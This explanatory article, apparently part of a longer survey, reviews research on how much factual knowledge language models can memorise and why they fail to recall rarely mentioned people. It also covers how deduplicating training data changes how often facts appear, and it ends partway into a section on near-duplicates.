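In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 500 million parameters to complete real facts about companies, such as their founding dates. The facts came from a table of 10 million companies, which includes the name of each company's legal representative. Lu, Li and colleagues defined capacity as the largest number of facts of which a model could memorise at least 95%, so they measured it in facts rather than bits.

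At a fixed number of epochs (passes over the training facts), capacity rose in a straight line with model size. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters correctly predicted the capacity of one eight times larger. These counts leave out the embedding table, the part of a model that converts each token into a list of numbers. For a model of a given size, capacity depended on the number of epochs, E:

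C = C* − α × e^(−βE)

C* is the highest capacity the model can reach, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Capacity rises quickly at first and levels off at about 1,000 epochs, consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's 1,000 exposures. To test this limit, Lu and colleagues trained a model on 10% more facts than C*, and it failed to memorise them all even after 3,000 epochs. Models trained for fewer than about 35 epochs memorised hardly any facts accurately.

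The paper's best-known estimate comes from a similar line for Wikidata, which contains about 15 billion facts. Memorising all of them in 100 epochs would take a model with about 1 trillion parameters, again not counting the embedding table. This estimate is an extrapolation, since the largest model trained for the paper was about two thousand times smaller. Models with a trillion parameters now exist, so size is no longer the obstacle it seemed in 2024. But developers usually train on most text only once or a few times, and a real model needs its parameters for much more than Wikidata.

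The estimate is equivalent to 67 parameters per fact. Storing a fact about Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people takes only about 10 parameters after 100 exposures. Part of the difference is probably that many Wikidata values, such as names and identification numbers, contain far more information than an invented person's employer, which is one of 263 options. Lu and colleagues may also have underestimated capacity by training for too short a time.

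### A new measurement in 2026

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, make this last criticism. They trained very small models on random facts for up to 40,000 exposures and searched much more thoroughly for good training settings. For each set of facts, they looked for the narrowest model that could learn all of them without a single error. A model's width, d, is the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token. For N facts, the minimum width was

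d = 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

Because the relationship is logarithmic, each small increase in width multiplies the number of facts a model can hold. Basareh and colleagues conclude that language models may be able to store much more than earlier studies suggested.

The conclusion depends on leaving the embedding table out of the parameter count. In these experiments, every entity (a person or thing) has its own token and therefore its own row in the table. With 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, the smallest successful model has 4,617 parameters outside the table and about 316,000 inside it. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, which is 152 bits per parameter without the table and 2.2 with it.

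Counting every parameter, Basareh and colleagues find between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest sets of facts, and the figure seems to be levelling off. This confirms Allen-Zhu and Li's result with a different method and far more training. It also suggests that learning to write sentences can't fully explain the difference between 2 and 3.6 bits, since these models had no sentences to learn. Requiring perfect recall may explain some of the difference, because partly learned facts don't count.

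The new study revises Lu and colleagues' finding that models stored a fact and its reverse separately, as if the two were unrelated. With better training settings, Basareh and colleagues' models needed less room to store relationships that work in both directions, such as "sibling of". This saving disappeared when the settings had only basic tuning.

Basareh and colleagues also tried facts whose frequencies followed Zipf's law and found similar capacity. This isn't evidence that a real model stores rare facts just as well as common ones, because even the rarest fact in their experiment appeared in every training step.

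### Why real models fall short

Models probably lack facts about little-known people mainly because they see each fact too few times in training. In the simple Zipf example, people in the long tail appear in two to three documents on average, and many of those documents won't mention a given fact. Even the lower figure of 1 bit per parameter requires 100 exposures to each fact.

A model can sometimes learn a fact from far fewer repetitions. Tan and colleagues inserted random eight-digit numbers, each attached to an invented user, in the data for a short round of further training. The model stored 4.5 of a number's 26.4 bits after three repetitions and 23.8 after 48. But there were only 36 numbers, and they came at the end of training, so little other data competed with them. A model is unlikely to learn a fact as well when it appears three times among trillions of tokens.

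Facts about people also share the parameters with everything else a model learns. Lu and colleagues found that models memorised fewer facts when they were trained at the same time on a language task, such as judging whether a review was positive. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) presented the same information about invented people as short biographies and as questions with answers, and found that even these two formats competed for capacity.

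Training also leaves some of a model's capacity unused. In the same study, a model with 35 million parameters recalled 83.8% of the facts about 15,000 people after training in which each fact appeared 5,780 times in biographies alone. At 2 bits per parameter, the model would have had room for more than 4,600 bits per person, far more than a few simple attributes should need.

Such losses occur partly because later training can overwrite what a model has already learned. Lu and colleagues trained a model on the names of companies' legal representatives, and it memorised 38.9% of them. After they trained it on the companies' registration numbers, its recall of the names fell to 0.1%. Ordinary training mixes different kinds of text, so the loss should be less severe. But a person who appears in only one or two documents may come up early in training and never again.

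In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) show that a model can fall far short of its capacity even when developers try to teach it facts. They trained existing models on 46 million facts from Wikidata, repeating the harder ones more often. The best model, a 13-billion-parameter Llama, scored 82% on a measure of how closely its answers matched the correct ones. At 2 bits per parameter, it had room for about 565 bits per fact, although some of that room was already taken up by what it had learned before. Models of every size did worse on the people and things that appeared in the fewest facts.

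## Why do small models lose rare people entirely?

Small models recall some frequent facts well and rare ones hardly at all, even though a model without room for every fact could in principle keep a little information about everyone, such as roughly when each person was born. Researchers have proposed two explanations. One is that storing a common fact lowers the training loss more than storing a rare one, so rare facts never get any capacity. The other is that facts interfere with one another inside the network, and the most weakly stored ones are lost.

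### Invented people in real web text

Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models only on invented biographies. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed similar biographies into FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and trained models with the Pythia architecture on the mixture. They then asked the models to complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" and counted only exact matches as correct.

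The researchers first varied model size from 14 million to 410 million parameters while keeping the biographies' share of the training text fixed. With 320,000 invented people, recall stayed near zero until the model reached a certain size, then climbed quickly to over 60%. When biographies made up more of the text, recall began to climb at a smaller model size.

They then kept the size at 70 million parameters and varied the share. The table gives averages over three runs.

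| Biographies' share of training text (%) | Facts recalled (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 7.3 |
| 35 | 27.5 |
| 40 | 40.4 |
| 45 | 58.1 |

Random guessing would score 0.44%, so the model recalled nothing at a share of 20%. It had enough capacity to store the biographies, which contain roughly 46 bits per person, or about 15 million bits in total. At 2 bits per parameter, a model of this size could hold 140 million bits.

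The model did not lack exposures either. Gu and colleagues trained it 16 times longer at the 20% share, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and recall was still near zero. Allen-Zhu and Li's models filled their capacity after 1,000 exposures. Recall seems to depend on how large a share of the training text a fact makes up, as well as how often the model sees it. The same number of mentions of a person therefore helps recall less in a larger corpus, because the same documents make up a smaller share of it.

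Gu and colleagues found the abrupt change both in exact-match scores, which can make gradual learning look sudden, and in the loss, which gives partial credit. They also found it in larger models. With 1.28 million people, a 410-million-parameter model scored near zero at a share of 30% and about 80% at 40%. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed a similar jump, though in short training runs with only 10,000 to 20,000 people.

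### Packing a knapsack

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating a fully trained model as if it made the best possible use of a fixed capacity. This is like packing a knapsack with a weight limit, where the best method is to start with the items worth most per kilogram. In a model, an item's weight is the number of bits it takes up, and its worth is how much it lowers the average loss.

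Suppose a fact comes up in a fraction f of the model's predictions. Each bit of the fact that the model stores saves one bit of loss whenever the fact comes up, so it saves an average of f bits per prediction. A date of birth takes more bits to store than a city, but it also saves more each time, so the average saving per stored bit is f for both.

Web text works differently, because the first bits capture very common patterns and later ones capture rarer patterns that save less. Gu and colleagues assume that the loss on web text falls as a power law, as it usually does in practice. For a model with a capacity of M bits,

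loss on web text = C + A × M^(−α)

C is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A and α are constants. The saving from one more bit is the slope of this curve:

saving per extra bit = αA ÷ M^(α+1)

Total loss is lowest when every bit goes where it saves most. While an extra bit saves more than f on web text, the fact gets no capacity at all. It becomes worth storing only once the saving on web text has fallen to f, so the threshold frequency is

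f* = αA ÷ M^(α+1)

This leaves out a factor for web text's share of the corpus, which is close to 1 when the facts are a small part of the corpus. Capacity is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the threshold follows the same power law in model size.

The argument also explains why recall climbs so steeply. Equally frequent facts all become worth storing at the same capacity, so any capacity beyond that goes to them until the model has stored them all. Longer training does not help the facts below the threshold, because it does not change f.

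Partly remembering everyone would make sense only if all facts were equally frequent. If one fact is more frequent than another, moving a bit of memory from the rarer fact to the more frequent one always lowers the loss, until the more frequent fact is fully stored. When two facts are equally frequent, half-storing both lowers the loss as much as fully storing one, so an even split is possible. Morris and colleagues found that a model divided its memory equally among its training texts when there were more than it could hold. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) shows that each fact becomes less accurate as more facts share a fixed amount of memory, but points out that limited memory does not by itself force facts to share in this way.

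### How far the threshold moves with size

To test the power law, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 invented people into 100 groups, gave each group a different frequency, and made the biographies 1% of the training text. For each model size, they found the most frequent group in which recall fell below 80%. That group's frequency was proportional to 1 ÷ M^1.152, where M is the model's size. The theory predicts an exponent of 1 + α, which is 1.283 because the loss on web text gave α = 0.283. The two exponents are close, which is good evidence for the theory because the prediction used no data on recall. However, the researchers lacked the resources to repeat every experiment.

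Suppose two models with 1 billion and 10 billion parameters are trained on the same corpus. To learn a fact, the smaller model needs it to appear 10^1.152 ≈ 14 times as often as the larger one does, or 19 times as often with the predicted exponent. If the larger model needs 50 documents that state the fact (an invented figure), the smaller one needs about 700 to 960. A footballer's birthplace stated in 200 documents would then be well above the larger model's threshold but well below the smaller one's.

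In the simple Zipf example, the most famous person appears in a million documents. 20,000 people appear in at least 50 documents, so the larger model could recall at most 2% of the million people named in the corpus. About 1,400 people appear in at least 700 documents and about 1,000 in at least 960, so the smaller model could recall at most about 0.1%.

Gu and colleagues also looked for the threshold in existing models, using PopQA and its Wikipedia page views. For each model, they estimated the lowest popularity above which it answered at least 60% of the questions correctly. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the logarithm of this threshold generally fell linearly with the logarithm of model size, though the slope differed between families. A similar line fitted to 30 models from several families is much less precise. When they used it to estimate GPT-4's size, the 95%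 interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

These results show that larger models can recall subjects that are less popular, but not that recall stops abruptly. The 60% is an average over all the subjects above the threshold, so the method would find a threshold even if recall declined gradually.

### Signal and noise

*Predictable Confabulations* attributes the loss of rare facts to interference. It assumes that a network represents each concept as a direction in a space with N dimensions. The network has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. As a result, reading out one concept also picks up a little of the others. Two nearly random directions typically overlap by about 1 ÷ √N.

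This overlap is noise, and a model recalls a concept when the signal, which is how strongly the network has encoded that concept, exceeds it. The signal grows with how often the concept appears in training. A model with more parameters has more dimensions and therefore less noise, so it can recall rarer concepts.

The evidence comes from scholarly references, not from facts about people. The researchers asked each model for ten references on each of 24 topics, from health to school dropout prevention in rural areas. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 by how well details such as its title, authors and year matched a real publication, and multiplied this by its relevance to the topic. The fitted formula is

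quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions. S is the number of works on the topic in the OpenAlex database, a proxy for how much the training corpus covers the topic. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) makes the curve S-shaped.

Across 16 dense models and 24 topics, the formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality (R² = 0.60). Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic coverage adds 18 points. The reported R² is higher within single model families, from 0.74 to 0.94, but each of those fits covers only three to six models. They also seem to use each model's average over all topics, which removes much of the scatter.

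The formula also gives the extra coverage needed to make up for a smaller model. On a topic with 10,000 works, it gives a quality of 0.37 for a model with 80 billion parameters and 0.12 for one with 8 billion. log₁₀ S has to rise by 1.48 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 3.2 to keep quality the same when P falls to a tenth, so the topic needs about 1,650 times as many works. That is 16.5 million, nearly twice as many as OpenAlex lists for energy, the largest topic in the study. When the researchers scored only whether the title was real, the fit implied that the topic would need 10,000 times as many works, rather than 1,650.

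These figures are far above the 14 to 19 times that Gu and colleagues' exponents imply, but they count works on a topic rather than mentions of a single fact. A new paper on malaria prevention mostly adds new facts and repeats only some of the old ones, so a topic can grow a thousandfold without any one fact becoming a thousand times as frequent. The two results would agree if a topic with ten times as many works mentioned each of its facts about 2.3 to 2.5 times as often. Nobody has measured whether it does, so we can't take 1,650 as the number of extra mentions a person would need.

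### How training drops a rare fact

The knapsack argument describes the best use of a model's capacity but does not explain how training arrives at it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, suggest a mechanism that combines competition for capacity with interference. They trained small artificial networks on 32 tasks of different frequency. Each network kept the features (the separate things it had to represent) that most reduced the total loss. A feature's effect on the loss depended on how often its task came up and how much the feature contributed to that task. Only wider networks had room for the features of rare tasks. Training ten times longer did not lower the loss further.

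To see what happened between exposures, the researchers repeatedly withheld a rare task for many steps and then presented it in one large batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned a little of the task each time, but training on the frequent tasks erased it before the rare task appeared again. Wide networks kept some of what they had learned and added to it. They had already learned the frequent tasks well, so training on them changed the networks' parameters only slightly.

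Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They inserted artificial tasks, such as learning an arbitrary order of 100 tokens, into ordinary training text. Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. In a 20-million-parameter model, the changes caused by ordinary text often overlapped with the direction that mattered for the task, but there was almost no overlap in a 1-billion-parameter model.

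If facts about people behave the same way, a small model may briefly have a faint memory of a rare person just after training on a page about them. But they may not, because these tasks have a general pattern to learn, while a birthplace is arbitrary. Even the rarest task also appeared about once every ten training steps, far more often than a person named in two or three documents.

### Which explanation fits better?

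The two accounts differ most in what they predict just below the threshold. According to the knapsack argument, a model that small stores nothing about an invented person, so it should assign the person's true city of birth no more probability than any other city. If noise is the cause, the true city should still get slightly more probability than the average wrong city, even if one of the wrong cities usually gets the most.

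The model-generated references in *Predictable Confabulations* seem to support a gradual loss. The study's checking tool fully confirmed 72% of the references from the 405-billion-parameter Llama and could not confirm 13%. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 30% and 42%. Many of the remaining references were real publications with a wrong detail, such as the year.

However, sharp thresholds for individual facts could produce the same result. A topic includes both famous and obscure papers, so the average over a topic would decline gradually even if the model either stored or lost each paper completely. A title and a year are separate facts, and a model could store one without the other. The papers that the smaller Llama referenced correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the largest Llama. Both accounts predict this difference.

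Gu and colleagues' results are closer to a true cut-off, especially since the abrupt change also appears in the loss. But the 70-million-parameter model's recall rose over a range, from 7% when the biographies' share was 30% to 58% when it was 45%. In one run at a share of 40%, the model recalled 46% of birth cities but only 17% of birth dates, although both appeared equally often. A date is harder to get exactly right because it has three parts, so the scoring may explain some of this difference.

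The knapsack argument requires the power law's exponent to be greater than 1, because α is positive. The simplest version of the noise account assumes that signal grows in proportion to frequency and N in proportion to parameters, which gives an exponent of 0.5. A model a tenth the size would then need a fact to be about three times as frequent, whereas the measured exponent of 1.152 implies 14 times. The measurement therefore favours the knapsack argument over this simple version, but the noise account could match it with different assumptions about how signal and N grow.

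A more decisive experiment would train models of several sizes on invented people who appear at known frequencies, then measure the probability of the right answer for each person below the threshold. It would need to measure this soon after a person appears in training and again much later, because Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a trace could form and then fade.

### Training on fewer people

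If a group of facts falls just below the threshold, removing some of them can help a model learn the rest. Gu and colleagues tested this on a 410-million-parameter model. They deleted the biographies of a random part of the 1.28 million people but kept the share of biographies fixed at 20%, so each remaining person appeared more often.

| People kept | Facts recalled, all 1.28 million people (%) | Facts recalled, people kept (%) |
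|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | 23.5 | about 93 |
| 640,000 | 37.5 | about 74 |
| 720,000 | 39.8 | about 70 |
| 800,000 | 1.2 | about 2 |
| 1,280,000 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The scores in the middle column seem to include the deleted people, about whom the model could only guess. The last column is an estimate that assumes this and subtracts the lucky guesses. Recall collapsed when the researchers kept 800,000 people instead of 720,000, because each person again appeared too rarely.

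Keeping 720,000 people meant deleting the other 560,000, so the model could learn nothing about them. The deletions didn't make anyone's facts harder to recall, because the model trained on everyone recalled nobody. They did slightly reduce the model's other abilities. Its average on five general tests was 1.1 percentage points lower than that of a model trained on web text alone.

Gu and colleagues also tried this with the opening paragraphs of about 275,000 real Wikipedia biographies, each with ten rewordings. Further training an existing 410-million-parameter model on only a random half of these people quadrupled the number of facts it learned. Another method kept everyone but added short entries with just a name, date of birth and occupation, so each fact appeared more often in the same amount of text. When these entries added 30% to the length of the biographies, the model learned 20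 times as many facts as without them. The researchers tested only the month and year of birth, so the experiment does not show whether the model recalled more of anything else about these people.

A developer could also choose which facts to remove instead of deleting them at random. In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) used the training loss to select facts from Wikipedia and make their frequencies more even. Their 110-million-parameter model then memorised 1.3 times as many facts as it did with ordinary training. This matched a model more than ten times larger, with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the full corpus.

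According to the plain-language summary of *Cram Less to Fit More*, the paper's method skips facts that take up space but can't be learned, and gives more weight to rarer facts that the model can learn. This would presumably help the model learn about moderately obscure people, whose facts are near the threshold of what it can learn. The method probably skips facts about the people mentioned least, such as a footballer whose birthplace appears on only two pages.

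## What does removing duplicate text do to the recall of rare names?

Ye and colleagues improved recall by choosing which facts a model trained on. Few developers select facts this way, but most delete repeated text before training, which changes how often each fact appears. This deduplication greatly reduces how often a model sees someone known from one widely copied page, but barely affects someone described on many different pages. No study has measured how it affects a model's recall of particular people, so we have to infer the effect from experiments on copied passages and invented biographies.

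### How developers find duplicates

Web pages often repeat the same text. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times in C4, a filtered web corpus whose makers had already removed repeated paragraphs. The paper introduced two deduplication methods that are still in common use.

One method searches for passages of at least 50 tokens that occur in more than one document. Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so the program builds a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Identical passages are next to each other in this list, so a single pass finds them. The program deletes the repeated passage and keeps the rest of the document. In C4, this removed 7% of the tokens.

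The other method finds whole documents that are nearly the same. It breaks each document into runs of five words and measures how many runs two documents share:

J = (runs that occur in both documents) ÷ (runs that occur in either)

Calculating J for every pair would again take too long, so a technique called MinHash estimates it. MinHash turns each document into a list of numbers, constructed so that any one number matches between two documents with probability J. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 numbers in 450 groups of 20. Two documents become a possible match if all 20 numbers agree in at least one group:

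chance of a match = 1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

They then confirmed each possible match by checking that the two texts had an edit similarity above 0.8, which roughly means that less than a fifth of the tokens differed. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes how to prepare web text in many languages, uses 14 groups of 8 and keeps one document from each cluster of similar ones. The table shows how the two settings treat different amounts of overlap.

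| Overlap (J) | Chance of a match, 450 groups of 20 (%) | Chance of a match, 14 groups of 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | under 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 21 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 56 |
| 0.8 | over 99 | 92 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 |

### Copies and regeneration

Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 and on two deduplicated versions of it, then had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. In the output of the model trained on the original corpus, 1.93% of tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. Removing near-duplicates from the corpus lowered this to 0.19%, and removing exact duplicates lowered it to 0.14%. When given the opening of a duplicated training text, the original model reproduced the continuation almost exactly more than 40% of the time.

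Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that passages occurring ten times in the training data appeared in models' output about 1,000 times as often as passages occurring once. At least over that range, the rate at which a model reproduces a passage grows roughly with the cube of the number of copies, so removing a few copies can reduce it a great deal.

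They also generated a million samples from each of two of Lee and colleagues' models. The model trained on the original C4 reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character training passages, while the one trained on the deduplicated version reproduced 68,090, about 21 times fewer. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that deduplication reduces memorisation, but it also tested Lee and colleagues' models, so the three results are not independent.

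All three studies measured verbatim memorisation. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate the drawbacks of deduplication, and mention answering questions from memory as a task that requires memorisation.

### Hubble's invented biographies

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied facts about people more directly by controlling how many copies of each biography a model saw. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 and 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination, they trained one model on the web text alone and another on the same text with extra documents inserted. They inserted each document a randomly chosen number of times: 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256.

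Many of these documents were biographies of invented people, written from a template. One describes Dora Sloan, an American competitive diver born in Phoenix, Arizona, on May 15, 1968, and gives her university, email address and a long identification code. The researchers also added the opening sentences of real judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, book passages, chat logs and test questions. The insertions made up less than 0.1% of the tokens and did not harm the models' general abilities.

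The makers of the web corpus had already deduplicated it, and Wei and colleagues removed another 7,540 documents that overlapped with the insertions, so the copy counts are accurate. The experiment shows what happens when copies remain, but it does not compare a corpus before and after deduplication.

One test uses a model's loss on a biography to try to tell whether the model trained on it. The table gives the probability that a biography from the training data has a lower loss than one the model never saw, so 0.5 is chance. Both models trained on 500 billion tokens.

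| Copies in training | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The larger model memorised text from fewer copies, and the smaller one needed almost four times as many to reach a similar score. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in all their other tests. Gu and colleagues' exponent would imply a factor of about nine for these two models, but their study measured correct answers, and a model can recognise a text without being able to answer questions about it.

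The 1-billion-parameter model seems to have kept a faint trace of text that it could hardly have recalled. It scored 0.56 at four copies, slightly above the 0.49 to 0.52 that an 8-billion-parameter model scored on the same comparisons without ever seeing the biographies. This is evidence against a completely sharp cut-off below which a small model stores nothing about rare people, although the trace may be of a biography's wording and not of the facts in it.

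### A larger corpus and an earlier page

When Wei and colleagues inserted the same documents into 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies on nearly every test, an effect they call dilution. This result agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that a fact's share of the training text matters as well as how often it appears, and extends that finding to a model with 8 billion parameters.

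A larger crawl usually finds more pages about well-known people and may find some about obscure ones. Dilution should be strongest for someone whose few pages were all already in the smaller corpus.

Wei and colleagues also trained six models with 1 billion parameters, inserting passages during only part of training. When all the insertions came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised the passages. When they came in the last quarter, it memorised more than when they were spread evenly. The researchers tracked some passages inserted 256 times, and even for these, memorisation peaked when the insertions ended and then declined.

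They recommend training on more text and putting sensitive text early to protect privacy. Anyone who wants a model to recall little-known people would have to do the opposite. Timing probably matters most for a person with only one page left after deduplication, because nothing later refreshes what the model learned from it.

### How much the questioner already knows

Wei and colleagues tested whether someone could extract a missing detail from the models, such as Dora Sloan's university. They varied how much of the biography the prompt supplied:

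- everything except the missing detail
- everything that comes before it in the biography
- the name and nationality
- the name alone.

The model either chose from a list of 10 candidates (15 for email addresses) or wrote the answer itself.

The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was close to 100% accurate at 16 copies when the prompt supplied most of the details. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the name, and it was lower when the model had to write the answer than when it had to choose one. The prompts with the most detail repeat the training text almost word for word, so they mainly test verbatim memorisation. Asking about a name alone is closer to what an ordinary user would do.

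The prompt template also affected the results. When the prompt contained only a name, or a name and nationality, accuracy generally fell for details that came later in the biography, probably because the prompt was less similar to the text that had preceded those details in training. Email addresses were an exception, as models could reconstruct them with every kind of prompt. For highly duplicated biographies, the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens picked the right address 86% of the time, although the wrong options shared many of its characters. Models could write the identification code, which came last in the biography, when given everything before it, but produced a generic sentence when given only a name. With a name and nationality, they chose the right occupation less than half the time, even at high copy counts, while they chose most other details almost perfectly.

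Some correct answers were guesses. Models not trained on the biographies could often infer a person's nationality from their name, as in the examples from Poerner and colleagues.

Wei and colleagues used chat logs to test whether a model links a person to something the person never states outright. In each chat, they gave one of the two speakers an invented username and withheld a short description of that speaker's interests. For chats inserted 64 times, the best model matched the description to the right one of ten usernames 34% of the time. When models were given the username instead, they picked the right description barely more often than chance.

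Wei and colleagues also tried to remove biographies from the model after training. They used three "unlearning" methods, which adjust a trained model's parameters, on half of the biographies that had appeared 256 times in the training data. All three methods also damaged the model's recall of the other half. Removing text before training is more precise because it doesn't alter the remaining pages.

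### Copies and varied mentions

A model learns different things from exact copies than from rewordings of the same facts, even though both count equally as exposures. To compare them, Wei and colleagues trained two more models on 100 billion tokens, replacing the copies of each biography with the same number of rewordings by GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. A program checked that every rewording contained all the person's details.

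The 8-billion-parameter model trained on rewordings chose the missing detail correctly 89% of the time when the prompt supplied all the others, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. But when the prompt gave only a name, the model trained on rewordings did better at high copy counts.

The advantage of training on rewordings depended on model size and the type of test. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on rewordings couldn't write any of the missing details. Varied mentions may therefore help only if the model is large enough to store the fact they share.

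The result for the larger model agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that small models could hardly use facts from biographies that always appeared in identical form. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found a related effect with their documents about invented events. Models improved least at answering questions when they trained on structured lists of the facts, even though training repeated the lists more often than the longer, more varied documents.

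In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues resumed the training of OLMo, an open model, and inserted invented passages. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either with identical wording or reworded each time. Others appeared only once. The researchers tracked how the probability that the model gave to the right words in test sentences changed after each exposure.

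The probability jumped after each exposure and then sank. Exact copies caused larger jumps but faster forgetting, so after 2,000 steps the gains from copied and reworded passages were about the same. A version with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion.

Chang and colleagues describe forgetting with a decay constant, a, fitted to the share of the gain that remains:

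share lost between steps t₁ and t₂ ≈ a × log(t₂ ÷ t₁)

The table shows the value of *a* for reworded test sentences in the larger model, at three points in its original training. A higher value means faster forgetting.

| Tokens already seen | Exact copies | Rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| 170 billion | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 500 billion | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 trillion | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Chang and colleagues suggest that slower forgetting helps explain why deduplication improves models, but the difference is small and disappears at the last point. The comparison also differs from deduplication, which replaces ten copies with one, not with ten rewordings. The passages that appeared once are closer to deduplication, and for them the probability rose once and then faded.

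Chang and colleagues also propose a "learnability threshold", a gap between exposures to a fact that is long enough for the model to lose everything it gained from one exposure before the next. If the gaps are longer than this, the model never learns the fact, however long training continues. Deduplication lengthens the gaps for anyone whose mentions are mostly copies.

### Fifty copies or fifty pages

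Suppose that a news agency publishes a story about a retired dentist that gives the dentist's birthplace, and 50 newspapers reprint it. A footballer's birthplace also appears on 50 pages, but a different person wrote each one. Suppose too that deduplication removes half of the corpus, about as much as developers removed from the RedPajama corpus to make SlimPajama.

| | Dentist | Footballer |
|---|---|---|
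| Pages that state the birthplace, before | 50 | 50 |
| Pages that state the birthplace, after | 1 | 50 |
| Share of the training text, compared with before | one twenty-fifth | double |

The footballer's share doubles because the same 50 pages now belong to a corpus half the size. If recall depends on share of the text, as Gu and colleagues' experiments suggest, deduplication should make the footballer easier to recall. This benefit disappears if the developer replaces the deleted text with new text that doesn't mention the footballer.

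The number of pages giving the dentist's birthplace drops far below any plausible threshold. If a 10-billion-parameter model needs 50 documents to learn a fact, the invented figure used earlier, it could have learned both birthplaces before deduplication but only the footballer's afterwards. The loss is probably smaller than the fall from 50 pages to one suggests, because models learn facts poorly from identical copies. But the copies would have had some value, since Hubble's models recalled some details from a name alone after training only on exact copies.

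Removing the duplicates greatly improves the dentist's privacy. If the rate of regeneration keeps rising with the cube of the number of copies, a model would be about 125,000 times as likely to reproduce the story word for word with 50 copies as with one. This is only a rough estimate, because it extends Kandpal and colleagues' tenfold comparison well beyond the figures given above.

Deduplication preserves all 50 mentions of the footballer's birthplace only if each page words it differently. Suppose that all 50 pages include the same 60-word profile from the club's website, and that only the profile gives the birthplace. The whole pages differ too much for MinHash to match them, but the 50-token method deletes the profile from 49 of them, leaving the birthplace on just one page. Lee and colleagues raise a similar concern about attribution. Text that credits an author often recurs across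 documents, so the method could delete the author's name from a work.

These predictions combine results from several experiments. To test them, researchers would have to train the same model separately on a corpus before and after deduplication, then ask about people whose pages they had counted in both versions.

### When two people look like one page

Near-duplicate removal can also delete the only page about someone, because it compares wording regardless of who a page describes. Lee and colleagues found that much of the text their method flagged in C4 and Wikipedia was computer-generated and identical except for names, places and dates. Most of the duplicates they saw in Wikipedia were automatically generated pages, such as the results of sports games.

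Consider a website that creates a 300-word page for every lower-league player from one template. Two players' pages differ in five separate words: surname, birthplace, birth year, club and position. A 300-word page contains 296 runs of five words, and each changed word affects up to five of them. The pages therefore share 271 runs and each has 25 of its own:

J = 271 ÷ (271 + 25 + 25) = 0.84

Either MinHash setting would match these pages at least 98% of the time, and Lee and colleagues' additional check would easily confirm the match. The program would keep one player's page and delete the other's, along with every equally similar page on the site.

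Nobody seems to have measured how many people deduplication removes from training corpora. It would rarely remove well-known people, who have plenty of other pages. If a player's only page were removed, the model could learn nothing about them, though a single page would probably have taught it very little.

### Evidence that deduplication can go too far

Developers have found some signs that the number of copies of a document is useful information, but they measured overall performance, not recall of people. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) warns that too much deduplication can lower quality, probably because the natural frequency of documents is informative. Its developers recorded how many web crawls each document appeared in, as a measure of how long it had lasted, and how many websites, as a measure of how widely it had spread.

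*FineWeb2* tested deduplication by training models in several languages on 350 billion tokens, before and after removing near-duplicates. Deduplication generally improved the models, but the gain varied greatly between languages, with no clear link to how much text existed in each. *FineWeb2* then deliberately repeated some documents, based on how many duplicates each had originally had. This method, called rehydration, helped even in languages where deduplication had done little.

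Rehydration would restore some exposures for the dentist whose story ran in 50 newspapers. It would add none for someone who appears on only one page, which nobody copied, and that page would become a slightly smaller share of the training text.

### Near-duplicates that survive

Some copies escape deduplication and can still help a model memorise a page. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much altered copies contribute by further training small existing models on artificial 100-token passages and altered versions of each. They then calculated how many exact copies would have produced the same memorisation. In the table, 1 means an altered copy counts as much as an exact one.

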